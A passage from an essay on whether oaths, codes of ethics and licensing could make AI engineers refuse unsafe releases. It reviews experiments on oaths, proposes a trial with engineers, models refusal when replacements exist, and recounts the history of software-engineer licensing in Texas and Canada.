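Previous research supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a review that combined 124 measured effects and found that oaths, pledges and honour codes increased honesty by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. But there were signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished, and correcting for this roughly halved the effect. Field studies of tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud had mixed results or found no effect.

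### Whether other people know about the oath

An oath may work because people don't want to see themselves as oath-breakers, or because they don't want others to see them that way. *Why do oaths work?* (Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment with 607 people that separated these motives. A player acting as a financial adviser saw three cards, each with a 50 percent chance of showing a star, and told an investor how many stars there were. More stars meant a better chance that the investment would pay off. The adviser earned money whenever the investor invested, even if the investment failed, and so had a reason to exaggerate.

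Without an oath, about 10 percent of advisers told the truth every time. The share rose to about 40 percent when advisers swore to be truthful but knew that investors had not heard about the oath, and to about 75 percent when both sides knew. Some lies could not be exposed, because the investor saw only one card and could not catch an adviser who announced two stars instead of one. The public oath cut the share of advisers who told even these lies from 87 percent to 23 percent.

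This is good evidence for having witnesses, and for telling the people who will rely on an engineer's work what the engineer has promised. It is also a reason to give less weight to the weak results for honour and trust in the tax game, where people made their promises on a computer with no one watching. An engineer who promises three colleagues that she will report failed tests has more to lose by breaking her word than someone who ticks a box at home.

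Investors did not trust advisers just because they had sworn an oath. When Kingsuwankul and colleagues paired investors with past advisers who had sworn to be truthful but mostly lied, the investors soon treated them much like advisers who had sworn nothing. Investors who knew nothing of the oath still came to trust the honest advisers. An AI company that hopes an oath will win over the public should expect people to judge it by its products.

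### Medical students who read the doctors' oath

The tax game tested promises of honesty, but a professional oath asks people to put others' interests before their own. *Professional norms and physician behavior* (Kesternich, Schumacher and Winter, 2014) tested the effect of such an oath on 132 medical students in Munich. All of them filled in a questionnaire, which for 37 of them included the Declaration of Geneva, a modern version of the Hippocratic oath, and a question about how important it was for doctors. The students then played games in which they could give up some of their own money to benefit another student or a charity.

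Students who had seen the oath gave 48 percent of the maximum on average, compared with 33 percent for the rest. The difference was largest when the money went to a children's hospice, so the oath seems to have had the most effect when patients stood to benefit. But only 37 students saw the oath, and they read it without swearing it. The sums were also small, with participants earning about six euros on average.

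In some of the other games, the students could help the recipient at the expense of three people, and often gained themselves. Those who had seen the oath were about 25 percent more generous with these people's money. They also cared less about waste. In the games where they paid for the gift themselves, the oath raised giving by the largest proportion when each euro given up helped the recipient least. The Declaration of Geneva puts the patient first and doesn't mention the people who pay for the treatment.

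This is a concern for any oath for AI engineers. An oath that tells engineers to put users first may make them more willing to give users what they want at the expense of others, such as the victims of a fraud that a chatbot helps write. The paramountcy clause avoids the problem by putting the public first. But a promise to the public is vaguer, and nobody knows whether it would have influenced the students as much as a promise about patients did.

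### Dutch bankers and accountants

Since 1 January 2015, Dutch law has required all 250,000 employees in the financial sector to take an oath, according to Loonen and Rutgers. Employees swear, among other things, to weigh everyone's interests carefully and make the customer's interests central, and a disciplinary system backs the oath. Loonen and Rutgers questioned 800 bankers and found that staff knew little about the oath and disliked it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). Kingsuwankul and colleagues surveyed 198 people in the Netherlands and found that almost half did not know about the oath or thought it unlikely that one existed.

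Because the law applied to all bankers at once, researchers cannot compare those who have sworn the oath with those who have not. *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2022) instead tested the effect of reminding bankers of their oath. Trained actors visited 201 bank branches, posing as customers who wanted to borrow €8,000 for a car although they had €12,000 in savings. A Dutch budgeting institute recommends that such a customer keep about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could pay for the car without borrowing, and a loan would mainly benefit the bank.

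In the 67 branches where the customer only asked for advice, 46.3 percent of advisers recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. In another 67, the customer first mentioned the banker's oath and asked what it was for, and the share was 29.9 percent. The remaining customers asked how the bank protected its clients' interests, without mentioning the oath, and the share was 35.8 percent.

This is the most useful experiment for anyone designing an oath for employees, because the advisers were at work, did not know they were being studied, and had to choose between their employer's interests and someone else's. But the sample was small, and a simple 95 percent interval for the effect of mentioning the oath runs from almost nothing to about 33 points. The main change was that more advisers gave neutral advice. They did not become much keener on savings, and the average strength of their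 recommendations hardly changed.

Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that the oath did more than draw attention to customers, because only the direct reminder had a significant effect. The evidence is thin, since the results for the two reminders differed by only six points, which chance could easily explain. Kingsuwankul and colleagues suggest that a customer who asks about the oath may also look like someone who might file a complaint. If so, the improvement came partly from fear of discipline, and an AI oath without a disciplinary body would not have the same effect.

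A different Dutch law comes closer to testing the oath itself. Since 2016, people with a professional accounting degree have had to swear an oath of integrity. Jonas Heese and two colleagues compared how accounts changed at companies whose finance directors had such a degree and at companies whose finance directors did not. *Can Integrity Pledges Improve Financial Reporting?* (2023), their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies whose finance director had to take the oath did less afterwards to make their profits look better. They used less aggressive accounting and were less inclined to cut spending on things like maintenance to hit targets. The team could study only the first three years under the law, so they could not tell whether the effect fades.

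Welch (2022), commenting on an early version of the study, pointed out that Dutch accounting was undergoing many other reforms at the same time. Finance directors trained as accountants were more likely to know about these reforms and to care about their profession's damaged reputation, so they could have become more careful even without the oath. Heese and his colleagues found no improvement where only the chief executive had an accounting degree. They attribute this to chief executives not usually preparing the accounts, but Welch's explanation fits the result equally well.

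The Dutch evidence gives some support to an oath that people are reminded of when they make a decision, but much less to a ceremony that staff forget. Ethics training may not make up for a forgotten oath, because an earlier trial in a Dutch bank, which Weitzel and Kirchler cite, found that a training programme had no effect on the advice customers received.

### From telling the truth to refusing an order

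The average participant in the tax game owed about 24 pence in tax, which was all they could gain by hiding everything. An engineer who refuses to approve a release can lose a salary, and perhaps company shares and a visa. People who keep a promise when 24 pence is at stake may break it when the stakes are a hundred thousand times higher.

The participants also knew what honesty required, since they had just seen how much they had earned, whereas engineers often disagree in good faith about whether a system is safe. Ruth's manager could tell himself that her sample was small and that the update would arrive in six weeks. An oath can make it harder for people to excuse an act they already recognise as wrong, but it does less to restrain those who have persuaded themselves that the act is right. This may be one reason the promises that defined dishonesty worked so well.

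Somebody who lies about income also acts alone and for private gain. At work, the pressure comes from a manager and the company gets most of the benefit. Refusing may mean letting down colleagues who have worked for months towards a release date, and loyalty, which most people count as a virtue, then conflicts with the oath. A truthful tax report also has an immediate benefit, whereas a refusal achieves nothing if the company finds someone else to sign.

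According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating devices but did not take their concerns to the authorities. They had already recognised the problem and told management about it, so a stronger sense of honesty might not have been enough to make them report their employer.

The experiments on honesty are therefore most relevant to duties that resemble filling in the tax report. Sebastian Hafenbrädl, who worked on the tax experiment, told IESE Insight that oaths may be especially useful where employees report information that others can hardly verify. A tester writing up the results of a safety test does this, and a one-line promise on the form could plausibly make the report more honest. There is hardly any evidence on whether oaths affect people's willingness to refuse work or report problems outside the company.

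### A trial with real engineers

A professional society could find out more with an experiment modelled on the Dutch bank visits. It would invite AI engineers from many employers to join a year-long study of professional practice, and divide them at random into three groups:

1. Engineers in the comparison group attend an hour's online class on writing clear test reports.
2. Those in the code group spend the hour on a code of ethics, including a worked case about a release.
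3. The oath group takes the same class as the code group. At the end, each engineer promises aloud, before three others, "I will not approve a safety report that leaves out a failed test."

Three months later, a company working with the society offers each engineer a paid half-day job reviewing a safety report before a model's release. The data show that the model failed a required test, which the report omits. A manager asks the engineer to approve the report anyway, saying that an update will fix the fault and that reviewers who keep to the schedule will be offered more work. The engineer does not know that the model is fictitious.

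The main outcome is whether, within two days, the engineer refuses in writing to approve the report or tells the safety contact named in the contract about the failed test. Anyone can check this from the messages without judging the engineer's motives. The delay matters because the tax game measured promises only minutes after people made them. The manager's request matters even more because it gives the engineer something to lose by refusing.

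Each engineer should also review a sound report, with the order of the two reports randomized. This would show whether the oath makes people refuse everything. An oath that doubled justified refusals would be less attractive if it also doubled unjustified ones, and companies would be right to resist it.

Because the trial involves deception, participants would need safeguards. Engineers would agree at the start that some paid work during the year might be part of the study, without learning which. An independent ethics committee would approve the plan, and everyone would receive full pay whatever they did. The society would explain the staged jobs afterwards and never give individual results to employers, since an engineer could lose a job over a poor result.

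The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose that half of the comparison group refuses or reports, and that the society would adopt the code if it raised this to 60 percent. There are two main comparisons, code against no code and oath against code alone, so each should meet a stricter significance level of 2.5 percent. For 80 percent power, the number of engineers in each group is

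(2.24 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 466.

That makes about 1,400 engineers in all, or 1,750 at the start if a fifth drop out. This is less than 2 percent of ACM's membership, though finding that many who work on AI would take some effort. At an assumed $300 a job, the two reviews would cost about $840,000, so a society would probably need a grant. Detecting a gain of five points instead of ten would take about 1,900 engineers per group.

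A small pilot should come first. Weitzel and Kirchler tried two versions of their bank visit, 20 times each, to check that enough advisers gave poor advice for a reminder to improve it. If nearly every engineer in the pilot refuses to approve the faulty report, the request is too blatant and leaves little room for a code to increase refusals.

An AI company could run a version of the trial with its own staff, using drills in its normal release process. Because colleagues talk, it would have to assign whole teams to each group. Teammates also tend to behave alike, so each additional person adds less information. With teams of eight and a modest within-team correlation of 0.05, the company would need about 35 percent more people. It could reduce that number by dropping the group that gets the code without the oath. Comparing the other two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level would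 take about 1,040 people in 130 teams. Smaller companies could pool their teams and have an outside researcher hold the data so that no manager learned who had refused.

Whoever runs the trial should register the plan in advance and publish the result even if the code and the oath do nothing. With 466 engineers in each group, a difference of zero would mean the true effect was probably no more than about six percentage points either way. A professional society that got this result would do better to spend its money on legal help for engineers who refuse than on oath ceremonies.

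## Why a code has to bind an engineer's replacements too

When an engineer refuses a task, her manager can usually give it to someone else. If the replacement does the work, the engineer may have lost her job without making anyone safer. A code that also binds the replacement could change this. The philosopher Michael Davis, who helped draft the 1999 software engineering code, made this argument about engineers in general in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991).

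### Refusing as an engineer

In their teaching module, Luegenbiehl and Davis call a code a "contract between professionals". The members of a profession cooperate because they can serve some ideal better together than alone. Each comes under pressure to cut corners, and the code protects those who resist by making it likely that their colleagues won't take advantage of them.

Without a code, an engineer can object only on personal grounds. Her employer may treat her scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make mistakes, and hire someone who lacks them. If engineers generally follow a code, she can refuse as an engineer, and her employer should expect the same answer from her replacement. Luegenbiehl and Davis think that when Robert Lund's boss told him to think like a manager the night before the *Challenger* launch, Lund should have replied that a company wanting a manager's answer should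 not have hired an engineer.

They also ask why Lund should obey the code when breaking it would help him. It can't be because he promised, since he might never have joined an engineering society. They answer that Lund benefits when other engineers put safety first, which makes him safer and lets him say no. To justify approving the launch, he would have to cite his own job and his company's contracts. He could not accept that excuse from other engineers, because the code exists to rule it out.

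This argument appeals to fairness, because a purely selfish engineer would do best if everyone else obeyed the code and she made an exception for herself. The argument also depends on engineers generally obeying the code. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that if engineers did not, the code would be a "dead letter" and Lund would have to rely on his own judgement. As evidence that engineers do obey, they cite the recommendation by Lund's staff against the launch. But the boss who pressed Lund to reverse that recommendation was also an engineer.

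In AI, it is also unclear who has joined the agreement. In an encyclopedia entry on engineering ethics, Davis writes that the profession never accepts "I didn't promise" as a defence, because people commit themselves to the code when they claim to be engineers. Many people who train AI models call themselves researchers or scientists, and could truthfully reply that they never claimed to be engineers.

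### The developer's social dilemma

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) makes a similar argument about AI. It describes developers who find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing it may make the tool perform worse, and when the developers complain, management may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The example generalises from the cases of developers who asked the researchers at conferences whether they should risk their jobs.

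Strümke and colleagues define a social dilemma as one in which society would do best if everyone behaved a certain way, but individuals don't because the personal sacrifice is too great. An AI developer wants society to have ethical AI, but she wants to keep her job more. They think a professional ethos, a shared and publicly known set of standards, would remove this conflict, because if she refused to do something, another member of the profession would be very unlikely to do it instead. They propose national organisations to register AI developers and maintain the code, and a mandatory licence for work on riskier systems.

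They base their proposal on medicine, where they say the code lets doctors refuse unethical work without fear of repercussions. They concede in a footnote that this protection is not foolproof, and they give no data on how often it works. They also acknowledge that codes may have less effect than they believe. Their case therefore rests mainly on their argument about replacements, which is easier to judge with numbers.

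### What a refusal is worth

Take Ruth, whose model exceeded her company's safety limit. Suppose she would lose 10, in months of salary or any other unit, by refusing to work on the release, and 20 if the release went ahead, whoever did the work. If the company finds a replacement 90 percent of the time, her refusal stops the release one time in ten and prevents an average loss of 2, which is less than the 10 she loses by refusing. If a shared code cuts the chance of replacement to 30 percent, refusing prevents an average loss of 14 and leaves her 4 better off on average.

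With these costs, refusal pays when

20 × (1 − chance of replacement) > 10,

which means that the chance of replacement has to be below 50 percent.

Refusing can be right even when it leaves the engineer worse off. If the release would also leave a thousand other people worse off by 20 each, Ruth's refusal spares them an average total loss of 2,000, even with a 90 percent chance that someone replaces her. She bears the whole loss from refusing and receives very little of the benefit, which makes her choice a social dilemma. A code that relies on people like Ruth to accept that loss will work only when they are willing to.

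The share of engineers the code must bind for Ruth's refusal to be worthwhile depends on how many people the company can ask before its deadline. The table shows that share, assuming that engineers not bound by the code accept the work nine times in ten and those bound by it always refuse. In the last column, one in five of the bound engineers instead ignores the code and accepts as often as everyone else.

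| People the company has time to ask | Share to bind if all obey | Share to bind if one in five ignores the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 56% |
| 3 | 77% | 96% |
| 10 | 93% | Even 100% is too few |

The generous estimate for ACM and IEEE together is 6 percent of engineers. If the company could ask only one person, a code that bound that share would lower the chance of replacement from 90 to about 85 percent.

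Whether a code works depends on what engineers expect of each other, as well as on who is bound by it. If Ruth thinks that few others would refuse, refusing isn't worth it for her, and her colleagues can reason the same way about her. A code can therefore fail even though everyone would gain if everyone followed it. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on a sociological theory of critical mass, which holds that collective action needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to start.

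The employer can also change Ruth's decision by offering a bonus. With a 30 percent chance of replacement, she is only 4 better off for refusing, so a bonus of 5 would make her better off giving in. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), based on a lecture course, warns students that almost everyone has a price and advises them to save money before they need to refuse anything. If savings and another job offer halved Ruth's loss from refusing, she would be better off refusing at any chance of replacement below 75 percent. Where the company could ask only one person, the code would then have to bind only 17 percent of engineers. Reducing what engineers lose by refusing can therefore have much the same effect as binding more of them.

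### Replacements who can start in time

A manager who says "if you don't do it, someone else will" assumes that a replacement is certain. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* replaces "will" with "might" and gives two reasons why the difference matters for mathematicians. Few people have their skills, and a new team may struggle to take over technical work if nobody from the old team explains it. A delay alone can also prevent harm, for example if the company's management changes in the meantime.

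The same lectures recommend that teams agree in advance on what they will not build, and that if one member objects, the others won't do the work either. If only six people understand Ruth's tests well enough to take over within the week, their promise to refuse could matter more to her than a national code. The company could still train or hire more testers, but waiting for them would at least delay the release.

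A team agreement is weaker against a company that plans ahead. It also has to exist before the dispute starts, since colleagues who first discuss the matter a week before a release will decide under the same pressure as Ruth.

### Rivals outside the code

Stopping one company's release doesn't help much if a rival then releases something equally dangerous. Suppose a code in Ruth's country has cut the chance that another engineer replaces her to 30 percent, so that refusing saves her 14 on average. If there is also a 50 percent chance that a foreign company would cause the same harm anyway, the saving falls to 7 and she is better off not refusing. For refusal to be worthwhile, the chance of the foreign company causing the harm has to be below 29 percent, or below 50 percent if every engineer in her country would refuse.

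Strümke and colleagues recognise that companies face a social dilemma too, because a company that behaves ethically may lose ground to its competitors. They argue that binding developers also solves this, since no company could then find anyone to do unethical work. But the registers they propose are national, and the argument only works if developers abroad are bound too.

The objection is strongest for harms that cross borders easily. If Ruth's model would help someone make a biological weapon, a foreign model with the same ability is nearly as dangerous to her. But refusing to build a hiring tool that rejects older applicants protects the people who would have applied through it, whatever companies elsewhere do. Delay also has some value. If the foreign model arrived late enough for better defences to halve the harm, Ruth's refusal would save her 10.5 instead of 7, just enough to make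 refusing worthwhile.

Refusing military work may become harder once rivals have agreed to it, as Google's contracts illustrate. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, even as its own researchers protested, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal, a number that later reached about a thousand.

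By then Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon had ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan about other changes since 2018: layoffs had weakened the staff's position, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists people used to organise. It isn't possible to tell from the two episodes which of these changes mattered most. Reis also sees signs of weaker resistance to military work across the large AI companies amid a supposed race with China, though she takes them from reports outside the academic literature.

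### AI systems as replacements

An AI system that can do Ruth's part of the work could also replace her, and a code for engineers doesn't bind it. If a code has cut the chance of a human replacement to 30 percent, a 29 percent chance that an AI system can take over is enough to make her lose more by refusing than she saves, just as it was with a foreign rival. If a foreign rival and an AI system each have a 20 percent chance of taking over, her saving falls from 14 to about 9, which is less than she loses by refusing.

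AI also weakens both reasons mathematicians are hard to replace. A company can run many copies of a capable system, so scarce skills matter less. An AI agent can also read an unfamiliar codebase without help from the old team. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that staff cuts driven by automation had already made it harder to organise the kind of protest that ended Maven.

An employer can also replace an engineer with her own past work. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* describes a hypothetical mathematician who refuses to build tools for spying on journalists but agrees to build tools for catching tax evaders. Her employer can then reuse the tax tools to spy on journalists.

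Someone still has to give the AI system its task. A code could forbid engineers to give an AI system any work that they would have to refuse themselves. As long as only engineers can direct the system, this rule would make it less likely to replace an engineer who refuses. Once managers without technical training can direct it, the code has to bind them too, or the rules have to require a named engineer's approval before release.

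AI systems may also refuse some tasks. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the document's instruction that Claude refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Training models to refuse could bind a lot of labour at once, because copies of one model will tend to give the same answer. But such a document is closer to a company policy than to an agreement among people who could replace one another. The company that wrote it can rewrite it, and a company that dislikes one model's refusals can try another model.

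### When engineers disagree

Everyone in a profession can accept the same code and still disagree about whether a particular project breaks it. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen ACM's code were willing to write emissions-cheating software. If developers in general were as willing, a company that could ask three of them would find at least one willing about 81 percent of the time, even if everyone who was unsure refused. The emissions case was also much clearer than most decisions about AI.

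The best reply is to make the shared duty narrow. Engineers who disagree about military work, or about the risk of human extinction, may still agree that nobody should hide a failed safety test. Strümke and colleagues want everyone a system affects to agree on what counts as ethical, rather than leaving developers to decide alone, but they point out that no procedure for reaching such an agreement exists. Until one does, a code can require engineers to refuse acts that are easy to identify and leave other refusals to individual conscience.

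A narrow duty also limits the damage when the refuser is wrong. One engineer's mistaken objection rarely stops a useful product when replacements are easy to find, but if the code binds the replacements too, the same mistake could keep a good medical tool from patients for months. Ruth's result had about a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so engineers who must respect a colleague's refusal should at least be able to ask for an independent check of the evidence.

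### When nobody can see who refuses

Davis's argument also requires engineers to know that others are obeying, but most refusals happen in private, so a manager can tell each member of a team that the others have agreed. Google and OpenAI employees described a similar tactic in a February 2026 open letter, during the dispute over military AI. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026).

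Nearly 900 employees of the two companies signed the letter, according to Fortune (2026). It let them see how many colleagues shared their view. The signatories asked the companies' leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands but did not commit to refusing the work themselves, so a manager looking for a replacement could still have asked any of them.

A rule about handovers can make refusals easier to see. Luegenbiehl and Davis mention that the first engineering codes forbade members to supplant one another, a rule the public had little reason to like because it restricted competition. A much narrower version would serve the public better. Before taking over a safety task, an engineer would have to ask her predecessor why he had stopped. If he had refused because the code forbade the work, she would have to refuse too, unless an independent check found him mistaken. Companies would need to let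 the two talk, since a confidentiality agreement that silenced the first engineer would defeat the rule.

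## Why software engineers are not licensed

A licence binds an engineer's replacements more firmly than a voluntary code does, because a manager cannot legally give licensed work to an unlicensed person. Software engineering is the closest precedent for AI engineering. Texas began to license software engineering as a distinct discipline in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. Few people sought the Texas licence or took the exam, mainly because hardly any jobs required a licence.

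### Texas recognises software engineering

Texas has licensed engineers since 1937. That March, a faulty gas connection caused an explosion that killed an estimated 298 people at a school in New London. Public pressure then led the legislature to set up a licensing board, according to SNAC's archive catalogue entry *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*.

In June 1998 the board recognised software engineering as a separate discipline. It had already licensed software engineers for almost four decades under headings such as electrical or industrial engineering, according to *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999). Speed, a former director of the board, writes that the legal limits on the word "engineer" threatened to cause hardship for the many people who already had "software engineer" on their business cards. The board wanted to give them a simpler route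 to a licence.

There was no national exam in software engineering, so the board instead required at least 16 years of engineering work, or 12 for people with an accredited engineering degree. Applicants also needed references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers, and someone who had spent a whole career at software companies might not have known that many.

The law covered less software than the new title suggested. Speed counts software for machines, power systems and other engineered equipment as engineering, because the people who write it have to understand the hardware. He generally excludes financial and business software, and adds that anyone who called such work software engineering was breaking the law. By his test, building an AI model that controls a power grid would probably count as engineering, but building a chatbot probably would not. The legal definition he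 quotes seems wider, because it covers work that needs an engineering education in applying "special knowledge of the mathematical, physical, or engineering sciences", and training a language model takes mathematics. But many people who train models have no engineering education, and they could cite this as evidence that the work doesn't need one.

Four years after the decision, two professors at Rice University in Houston wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that it had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about a licence, and former students at Texas software companies said it was basically invisible there. The professors had been sceptical from the outset and relied on their own contacts, but later exam figures suggest they were right. The one change Rice made was to rename its software engineering course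 "software construction".

### ACM withdraws

The Texas board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help it set exams. The two societies had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession, which produced their joint code of ethics in 1999. In March 1999 ACM appointed a panel to consider licensing, and in May its council voted against licensing software engineers, calling it premature and unlikely to make software more reliable.

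*Not Now, Not Like This*, an article explaining the council's position, says the panel asked the Texas board's representatives why they wanted to license software engineers. They answered, "To assure the public safety." The panel agreed that no licence possible at the time could do that. Some members still wanted ACM to help because they thought states would go ahead anyway. The majority feared that ACM's help would look like an endorsement and persuade the public that experts knew how to make software safe.

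ACM stopped working on the Texas exam and asked the board to remove ACM's name from its website. At first ACM stayed on a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, but it left in June 2000 because its council thought the committee had become too concerned with licensing. ACM did not object to computing becoming a profession, but argued that a field could be one without licensing.

ACM also asked a task force under John Knight and Nancy Leveson to study software that people's safety depends on. The task force met NSPE's directors, the head of the group that provides the PE exams, safety regulators and supporters of licensing. It concluded unanimously that a PE licence for work on such software would be neither practical nor effective, and might do harm (Knight and Leveson, *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, 2002).

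The IEEE Computer Society continued without ACM. It developed a national exam with NSPE, the Texas board and IEEE-USA, which represents IEEE's American members, and from 2007 the group worked with NCEES to promote licensing, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported that ten state boards wrote in support. Texas had stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006, so for the next seven years those who wanted a licence there had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering.

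### An exam that few people took

NCEES first offered the software exam in April 2013. By early 2018, 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings, according to NCEES. Another 19 had registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board voted to drop the software exam after April 2019. The April 2018 and April 2019 sittings are unlikely to have raised the total much above 100.

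In April 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. Tim Miller, NCEES's director of exam services, told NSPE that the discussion had covered how many software graduates took the earlier exam on engineering fundamentals, since people who skipped it were unlikely to take the software exam. He also thought that "it's tough to get people to take the exam" where state boards did not regulate software engineering.

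Britain had a similar experience with a voluntary title. By 1999, British software engineers had been able to become chartered engineers for almost a decade, if they could show enough education, training and experience and pass an interview. In a sidebar to Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge writes that only a small minority of software developers had done so. He suspected that employers didn't ask for the title because they thought few people had it, and that developers didn't apply because no employer asked for it. Few AI engineers would probably get a voluntary licence either, unless a law, an insurer or some large customers required it.

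### The industrial exemption

The Texas licence would not have reached most software companies even if software engineers had wanted it. Under the state's industrial exemption, as Speed describes it, engineers need no licence if they meet four conditions:

- They practise engineering only for their full-time employer.
- They work only on the employer's facilities or on products that it manufactures.
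- They do not use an engineering title outside the company.
- They do not claim to be qualified to offer engineering services to anyone else.

When Knight and Leveson looked into licensing, nearly every state exempted company employees, and often federal government staff as well.

Suppose Texas declared the testing of language models to be engineering, and Ruth worked there as a full-time employee, testing her own company's model and selling her services to nobody else. She would not need a licence, and neither would her manager or any colleague he asked to take over from her. She would only have to avoid calling herself an engineer in public, a habit Speed calls "title abstinence". A freelance tester hired by the company for a week would need a licence, and so, probably, would a small consultancy that adapted the model for a clinic, even though they would have the least say over the release.

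*Not Now, Not Like This* makes the same complaint about the Texas scheme, which covered consultants but not the staff of companies that made safety-critical systems.

The exemption might not cover some AI companies. It applies to work on products that the employer manufactures, and a company that charges customers for access to a model running on its own computers is arguably selling a service. A state board could test that argument in court, but it would be a strange basis for a licensing system.

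The usual reason for exempting company staff is that a company can judge its own engineers better than a member of the public can judge a consultant. The Rice professors make a similar argument about independent developers, whose clients are mostly corporations able to tell "professionals and charlatans" apart. This is a good reason if the licence exists to protect the buyer, but it doesn't address harm to third parties, such as the victims of fraud.

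Even without the exemption, most AI staff might not need a licence. In 2001, about 40 percent of American civil engineers were licensed, compared with about 10 percent of electrical engineers. Many civil engineers design roads and buildings whose plans go to state agencies for approval, but Knight and Leveson point out that only the person who authorises the plans has to hold a licence, however many people worked on them. A legislature that repealed the exemption for AI companies would still have to decide whether to license everyone who does the work or only those who approve it.

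### The word "engineer" in Canada

Canadian regulators have gone further in accepting software engineers. Ontario and British Columbia announced in 1999 that they would license them. Most of the disputes since then have been about who may use the title. In nearly all of Canada, people need a licence to use any title containing the word "engineer", even one their employer chose, according to Engineers Canada's *Use of professional title and designations*. In one early dispute, engineering bodies sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for starting a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty, and the two sides agreed to mediation.

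In August 2022, Canada's 12 engineering regulators and their national organisation, Engineers Canada, repeated that the rule covers software engineers. Their statement, *Engineering regulators reiterate licensure requirements for those using software engineer* (Engineers Canada, 2022), compares the title to that of a medical doctor. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, went to court to stop the use of the title by iStock, which sells stock photographs, and Jobber, an Edmonton company whose software handles invoices. Jobber's chief executive threatened to move its headquarters out of the province. He and other technology executives said the rule made it harder to recruit (Snyder, 2024, *Engineering regulators stand firm as ‘software engineer’ spat shows signs of spilling*).

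Alberta's government sided with the companies, and on 6 November 2023 it introduced a bill to let anyone use the title "software engineer". Three days later a judge dismissed APEGA's application (APEGA, 2023). The judge had found that the companies' software engineers were not practising engineering (Mondaq, *Software engineer an industry norm or a professional designation*). The new law took effect on 7 December and APEGA appealed the next day (Mondaq, *Eye On Regulation*, 2024), but the appeal court declined to hear the case because the law had settled the dispute.

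The new law lets people call themselves software engineers without a licence, but it did not change who needs a licence to do engineering work. Nagendran (2023), then APEGA's chief executive, stressed in *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* that people who practise engineering in the technology industry still needed one. He had offered a compromise in which unlicensed staff would add "non-registered" to the title. APEGA (2024) reads the exemption as covering only the exact title "software engineer". The minister can add related titles, so people in Alberta who call themselves AI engineers would need to check whether that title has been added.

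Other provinces have not followed. In April 2024 a Toronto data company said Ontario's regulator had given it 15 days to remove the title from its website, and the province's attorney general told Snyder he was not considering changing the law. British Columbia's regulator planned to start holding registered firms to the rule in January 2026 (Engineers and Geoscientists BC, *Enforcement of Title for Firms Starts January 1*, 2025). Alberta has passed a general law on professions to replace its engineering act, and APEGA (2025) expected to come under it in early 2027, so the rules there may change again.

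A protected title achieves little by itself, which is a lesson for drafters of an AI licence. Engineers Canada suggests that people without a licence use "data scientist" instead. If Ruth's company operated in Ontario, it could comply with the rule by changing her title to data scientist, and she would still run the same tests for the same manager. The regulators argue that calling an unlicensed person an "engineer" misleads the public. That is a fair concern when a homeowner hires someone to inspect a roof, but few people who use a chatbot ever learn the job titles of those who tested it.

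### The case against licensing, and some replies

Some of ACM's objections were specific to the PE licence as American states ran it around 2000, but others would apply to almost any licence for AI engineers.

The most basic reason is that nobody can set a fair exam on a subject whose experts disagree about what a competent person knows. An IEEE committee was trying to write down the essential knowledge of software engineering, but Knight and Leveson note that it had explicitly left out what safety-critical software requires. The exam's format made this worse. NCEES had moved to multiple choice because candidates who lost marks on subjectively graded questions had brought legal challenges. Each question therefore needed one correct answer and others that were demonstrably wrong. Knight and Leveson doubted that any such test could measure skill in building safe software.

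AI engineering has even less agreed knowledge than software engineering. Sharma reports that the legal scholar Bryan Choi has considered holding software engineers to a professional standard of care but doubts that such a standard suits AI engineers, because their field is new and has no consensus on standards. She replies that these are "the very reasons for professionalization", which would force the field to mature.

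Her reply is convincing about conduct but much less so about technique. A licensing board can require testers to report every failed test, but it cannot discover how to make a language model safe by putting the question in an exam. The exam might even teach a generation of engineers the wrong answer. The Rice professors believed that accreditation, the outside approval of degree courses, had already stifled new teaching in other branches of engineering. An early AI exam would do better to stick to what people already know, such as how much a trial with 40 volunteers in each group can prove. NCEES eventually wrote a software exam, but too few people took it to show whether those who passed built safer systems.

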